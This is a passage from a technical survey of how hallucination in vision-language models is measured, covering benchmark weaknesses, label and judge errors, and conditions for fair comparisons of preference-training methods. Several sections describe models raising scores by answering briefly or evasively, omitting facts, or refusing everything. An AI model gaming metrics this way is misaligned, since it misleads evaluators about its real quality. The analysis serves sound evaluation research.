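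A model's MMHal-Bench grade can also rise when its answers get worse in other ways. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well on the benchmark, and one of their SFT experiments seems to show this. Adding yes/no questions to LLaVA's training data raised its MMHal-Bench grade from 1.3 to 2.0, close to the final LLaVA-RLHF model's 2.1, and its POPE score from 76.0 to 82.0. But its LLaVA-Bench score, which measures helpfulness, fell from 81.0 to 30.4. Sun and colleagues recommend using MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench together.

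RLHF-V shows a milder version of the same conflict. The table gives results that Yu and colleagues published with RLHF-V. The first two columns give the percentage of answers with hallucinations, so lower is better. The last two give LLaVA-Bench scores, so higher is better.

| Model | Object HalBench | MHumanEval | Detailed description | Complex reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin (RLHF-V's base model) | 50.5 | 74.7 | 79.7 | 97.7 |
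| RLHF-V | 12.2 | 55.5 | 75.3 | 91.6 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 38.1 | 72.6 | 74.3 | 111.4 |
| LRV | 32.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6 | 45.9 | 102.5 | 106.7 |

LRV is an older model whose developers reduced hallucination partly by limiting the length of its answers. It beats LLaVA-RLHF on Object HalBench but does worse on everything else in the table, including the human evaluation.

RLHF-V hallucinates far less than LLaVA-RLHF but scores 20 points lower on complex reasoning in LLaVA-Bench. The gap may reflect answer length rather than worse reasoning, because GPT-4 grades the benchmark, and Sun and colleagues note that automated judges may favor longer answers. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-RLHF takes three paragraphs to answer what time of day a kitchen photograph was taken, and cites the bottles, cups and potted plant as further evidence of daytime.

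The later *RLAIF-V* paper tested trustworthiness and overall quality separately. Yu and colleagues built RefoMB, a benchmark of 360 open-ended instructions about 120 images, in which a judge compares each answer with GPT-4V's. On the 99 instructions for which they report results, the 12B RLAIF-V model had a win rate of 58.1% on trustworthiness but only 28.3% overall. Its hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 4.5%, compared with 13.6% for GPT-4V. So the claim that this model surpasses GPT-4V holds for several measures of hallucination but not for the general quality of its answers.

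### Comparisons between different base models

*RLHF-V* reports in its abstract that its model, trained on 1,400 human annotations, outperformed LLaVA-RLHF, which used 10,000. Both numbers are correct, but the models differed in much more than their preference data. RLHF-V used Muffin, with the BEiT-3 vision encoder, 448-pixel images and the language model Vicuna 1.0. LLaVA-RLHF used a CLIP encoder, 336-pixel images and Vicuna 1.5. Their SFT data and training algorithms also differed.

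Some of these differences, such as the newer language model, probably favored LLaVA-RLHF, so the comparison isn't simply biased towards RLHF-V. But nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the annotations. Yu and colleagues' table includes the original LLaVA but not the SFT model from which LLaVA-RLHF started, so it doesn't show what effect the 10,000 comparisons had.

The base model can matter as much as the preference training. LLaVA-1.5, which had no preference training, hallucinated in 61.0% of its answers on MHumanEval, compared with 72.6% for LLaVA-RLHF. On MMHal-Bench, human judges found hallucinations in 52.1% of LLaVA-1.5's answers, the same rate as for RLHF-V.

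The RLAIF-V experiments offer a better comparison because they trained the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on different preference data for the same prompts. On Object HalBench, the hallucination rate was 28.5% with RLHF-V's data and 10.1% with RLAIF-V's. Comparing the finished models would have hidden most of this difference, since RLHF-V scored 12.2% and the 7B RLAIF-V model 10.5%.

However, the test was not neutral, even with a single base model, because only RLAIF-V's pairs contained that model's own answers. With Muffin as the base model, RLHF-V's corrections to Muffin's mistakes might have done better. The gap was also much smaller on AMBER's yes/no questions, where accuracy was 76.4% with RLHF-V's data and 80.1% with RLAIF-V's. The experiment shows which data worked better for one model, mainly for errors about objects.

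### Hallucinating less by saying less

A shorter answer gives a model fewer opportunities to make a mistake. If each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being absent from the image, and the errors are independent, a description with ten objects will contain at least one hallucination about 40% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$). With five objects, the share of responses with hallucinations falls to 23%, although the model is no more accurate about any object.

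Measuring the share of mentions that are wrong avoids this problem, but a model can still lower that share by leaving out the objects it is worst at identifying, such as small things in the background.

Rewording a prompt can change how much a model writes and how often it hallucinates, even when its weights stay the same. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, tested AMBER with the prompts "Describe the image." and "Provide a description of the image." One version of InstructBLIP, an older VLM, wrote 105 words on average for the first prompt and 10 for the second, and the share of objects it mentioned that were not in the image fell from 15.1% to 3.7%. Another model, Otter, wrote more with the second prompt (63 words instead of 47), and its share rose from 10.2% to 12.8%.

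Reinforcement learning can also reduce false claims by making descriptions less complete. This happened when Long and colleagues used GRPO and DAPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to avoid false claims about objects. The loss also showed up on FaithScore, an open-ended test that uses a language model to split each description into separate facts and check them, rather than relying on a fixed list of objects. Detailed descriptions contained an average of 41.6 facts before training, 31.7 after GRPO and 24.3 after DAPO. The share of facts that were correct went up, so reporting only this share would have made both runs look successful.

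SCAPO, which rewards each clause separately, scored higher on faithfulness than the original model while keeping about as many facts, so online training doesn't have to raise faithfulness by cutting facts.

The gains from cheaper methods do not all come from models saying less. RLAIF-V reduced hallucination without making the model mention fewer of the objects in AMBER's images, whereas Bunny mentioned fewer after mDPO training. RLHF-V also reduced hallucinated mentions by more than shorter answers alone probably would.

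### Errors in the labels

POPE appears to avoid the length problem because every answer is yes or no, but its answer key comes from the COCO labels, some of which are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people check all 500 images. Of the questions marked "yes", they found that 9.3% should have been "no" and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, one image labeled as containing a motorcycle showed a scooter. Of the questions marked "no", 1.7% should have been "yes" and 4.3% were ambiguous.

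These errors affect some models more than others, because a model that answers "yes" too readily gets credit when the key wrongly marks an object as present. InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions and had the highest average F1 of the 17 models. With the corrected key, it fell to tenth. PaliGemma2-3B, which answered "yes" to 41%, rose from fourteenth to fourth.

Correcting POPE's labels could change the measured effect of preference training. After RLHF, LLaVA-RLHF 7B answered "yes" less often and its POPE score fell slightly. Some of the new "no" answers that were marked wrong may have been right, although Neuhaus and Hein did not test that model.

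Two sizes of InternVL2.5 were tested with and without MPO, the offline method that InternVL3.5 later combined with online training. In the table, "false yes answers" covers the adversarial POPE questions whose answer is "no" in the original key, and gives the share that the model answered "yes".

| Model | F1, original key | F1, corrected key | False yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7 | 91.1 | 23% |
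| with MPO | 89.4 | 90.6 | 25% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 | 91.3 | 24% |
| with MPO | 88.8 | 88.2 | 34% |

The 26B model agreed much more often that an absent object was present. Its score fell by 1.3 points under the original labels and 3.1 under the corrected ones, so the label errors hid more than half of the drop. In InternVL3.5, MPO raised scores on mathematics and logic, but those gains are weak evidence that a model will also make fewer false claims about images.

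POPE has other weaknesses that better labels do not fix. Neuhaus and Hein note that even with the corrected key, many models answer more than 90% of both the "yes" and "no" questions correctly. *DASH* (2025) also describes POPE as saturated, because so many of the remaining false positives come from label noise.

Scores also depend on how the questions are worded. When Yan and colleagues rewrote the questions in negative form and reversed the correct answers, accuracy for Qwen-VL-7B fell from 79.1% to 50.0%, and the model answered "yes" only 2.1% of the time. Across 20 versions of nine VLMs, the correlation between scores on the original and reworded questions was only 0.36. These were older models, and newer ones may handle negation better, but their developers would have to test this.

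### Errors by the judge

Developers usually rely on another model to find mistakes in open-ended answers. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether an MMHal-Bench answer contained a hallucination. That check covered answers from only two models, including LLaVA-13B, and the researchers had chosen the questions because LLaVA-13B hallucinated on them. A judge that marked every LLaVA-13B answer as a hallucination would also have agreed with people often.

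Yu and colleagues used human judges to evaluate RLHF-V because they found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on the same benchmark from the incomplete text descriptions it received. The judges found hallucinations in 52.1% of answers from each of RLHF-V and Qwen-VL-Chat. The later *RLAIF-V* paper used GPT-4 as the judge and reported rates of 51.0% for RLHF-V and 38.5% for Qwen-VL-Chat, a gap of 12 answers out of 96. The models may have written new answers for the second test, which could explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

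Yan and colleagues measured how closely benchmark results followed human evaluation across models. The correlation was 0.75 for MMHal-Bench, with GPT-4o as the judge, and 0.96 for POPE. The POPE result means only that POPE's automatic scoring of yes/no answers is close to a person's, not that POPE predicts how a model describes a picture.

Judges may do badly because they have to grade the severity of hallucinations, according to the paper that introduced the HQH benchmark. In HQH, the judge instead decides whether the main answer matches a reference and then counts any additional false claims. This raised the correlation with human evaluation to 0.96. RLAIF-V improved its preference labels in a similar way, by replacing one judgment of a long answer with several simple ones.

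HQH also shows that checking only the main answer can miss errors elsewhere in a response. GLM-4V-9B gave a wrong main answer to 32.1% of the questions, but 42.2% of its responses contained an error somewhere. Training only on whether the main answer is right does not directly penalize the false claims around it.

Small test sets also add uncertainty. For a hallucination rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with MMHal-Bench's 96 questions and 8 points with MHumanEval's 146. RLHF-V's 19-point improvement on MHumanEval is unlikely to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences between variants of one method could be. Comparing two models on the same questions gives a somewhat more precise result, but others can check it only if the developer publishes the individual answers.

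### General ability and the alignment tax

The table gives general benchmark scores for PPO and several cheaper methods, since hallucination tests don't show whether a model has lost other abilities. Higher scores are better. MMMU has university-level questions with images, and the two DPO rows are from Apple's comparison of stored and fresh pairs.

| Training | Base model | Benchmark | Before | After |
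|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (LLaVA-RLHF) | LLaVA 7B | MMBench | 52.1 | 51.4 |
| PPO (LLaVA-RLHF) | LLaVA 13B | MMBench | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| DPO, stored pairs | LLaVA-1.6-7B | MM-Vet | 43.9 | 40.6 |
| DPO, fresh pairs | LLaVA-1.6-7B | MM-Vet | 43.9 | 43.3 |
| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMStar | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| RLAIF-V | OmniLMM 12B | MMStar | 39.7 | 40.9 |
| SCAPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMBench | 84.8 | 84.4 |
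| SCAPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMMU | 53.8 | 53.8 |

These scores give no evidence that removing the reward model or the value model causes a larger alignment tax. The biggest loss came from DPO on stored pairs, but RLAIF-V also used DPO and its models improved slightly. The source of the pairs is a more likely explanation than the algorithm, because RLAIF-V's pairs, like the fresh ones in Apple's test, contained the policy's own answers.

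These benchmarks can miss larger losses on other tasks. Long and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several methods and tested its descriptions and its answers to direct questions. The caption score combines accuracy and completeness. The last two columns are from the PhD benchmark, in which some questions come with false text about the image and others use generated images that contradict common sense. Higher scores are better in every column.

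| Training | Captions, AMBER | Yes/no accuracy, AMBER | PhD, false text | PhD, strange images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 83.9 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 71.8 | 52.4 | 67.9 |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 82.9 | 66.7 | 67.4 |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 85.4 | 52.7 | 69.5 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 83.8 | 63.5 | 61.8 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 87.4 | 67.5 | 68.2 |

DPO slightly improved the captions but lowered accuracy on yes/no questions by 12 points. OPA-DPO made the captions worse but raised yes/no accuracy. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether the benchmark tests captions or yes/no questions.

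The table does not compare offline and online training fairly. The DPO variants learned from answers labeled by a 27B VLM, while GRPO and SCAPO used the researchers' checked list of objects. SCAPO also had the advantage of writing a description before answering a question.

### Unfamiliar images

Every method in the table did better than the original model on strange images, and the four methods other than GRPO gained about 8 to 10 points. Preference training can apparently make a model rely less on what usually appears in a picture. But DPO and OPA-DPO did about 10 points worse than the original model when the accompanying text was false, so they did not make the model more robust in general.

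In a related test, Yu and colleagues compared how often models hallucinated common objects in all pictures and in scenes where those objects are typical, such as a person in a street. On average over four kinds of scene, the rate rose by 1.7 points for their model, RLHF-V, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 5.2 for LLaVA-RLHF. They conclude that RLHF-V is more robust than GPT-4V.

RLHF-V's smaller increase partly reflects its lower starting rate. In living rooms, its rate rose from 5.5% to 8.0% and LLaVA-RLHF's rose from 23.7% to 34.5%, a relative increase of about 45% for both. RLHF-V made fewer mistakes, but typical scenes still caused some of them, and in streets its rate doubled from 2.3% to 4.6%.

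All these scenes come from COCO, as do the images in Object HalBench and the usual version of POPE. RLAIF-V and SCAPO also trained on COCO images, although Long and colleagues kept their training images separate from the test images. MMHal-Bench uses new questions about images from another collection, OpenImages. RLAIF-V reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate much less on MMHal-Bench than on Object HalBench. Unfamiliar images may explain only part of this difference, because MMHal-Bench also covers more kinds of error.

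*DASH* looks for failures using images that contain things often found with an object but not the object itself. These images should reveal systematic errors that a random sample of everyday photographs would miss.

### Uncertainty and safety

An honest model should also indicate when it is unsure. Sun and colleagues told their crowdworkers that the assistant should express uncertainty without misleading the user, but the benchmarks for LLaVA-RLHF, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V do not measure this. POPE requires a yes or no answer, and a test that only matches object names gives "there may be a helmet" the same score as "there is a helmet".

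LLaVA-RLHF's answer about the parked motorcycle shows why cautious language isn't enough evidence of calibration. The model said that the image did not provide enough information, then added that the rider could be a man or a woman, when in fact nobody was riding the motorcycle. To test calibration, researchers would ask for a confidence level with each claim and check whether claims made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Without such a test, there is no basis for saying that a cheaper method preserves calibration.

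Safety also needs its own test. MM-RLHF cut unsafe behavior by about two thirds while barely changing the hallucination rate on Object HalBench, so one result can't substitute for the other. SPA-VL showed that DPO can make a model refuse nearly all harmful requests. Both projects included safety in their preference data, whereas RLAIF-V's labels cover only factual claims, and none of its six benchmarks tests safety.

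Safety scores have a problem similar to the length problem, because a model can improve its score by refusing everything. In the PrefMind experiments, DPO made the 2B model's answers safer but much less effective, so researchers have to report both safety and effectiveness.

### What a fair comparison should report

A comparison between a cheaper method and full RLHF should meet at least five conditions:

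1. Both methods start from the same model, after the same SFT. The results include that model's scores, so readers can see what the preference training added.
2. Both use the same images, prompts and preference labels. If a method needs a different kind of label, such as a correction instead of a comparison, the paper gives the hours of human work for each.
3. Every hallucination rate comes with the average answer length and a measure of how much correct information the answers contain. Testing a second wording of the prompt would show whether the result depends on length.
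4. The paper reports general ability before and after training, on open-ended tasks as well as multiple-choice questions. If it claims better alignment rather than just fewer hallucinations, it also tests safety, helpfulness on harmless requests and calibration.
5. The compute total includes sampling answers, labeling them, training any reward model and generating rollouts, as well as the final training run. It also includes extra work at inference, such as SCAPO's descriptions before yes/no answers.

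Including the cost of data collection can change which method looks cheapest. The figure for RLHF-V's short training run leaves out the annotators' time, and collecting the data for RLAIF-V took several times as long as the final training.
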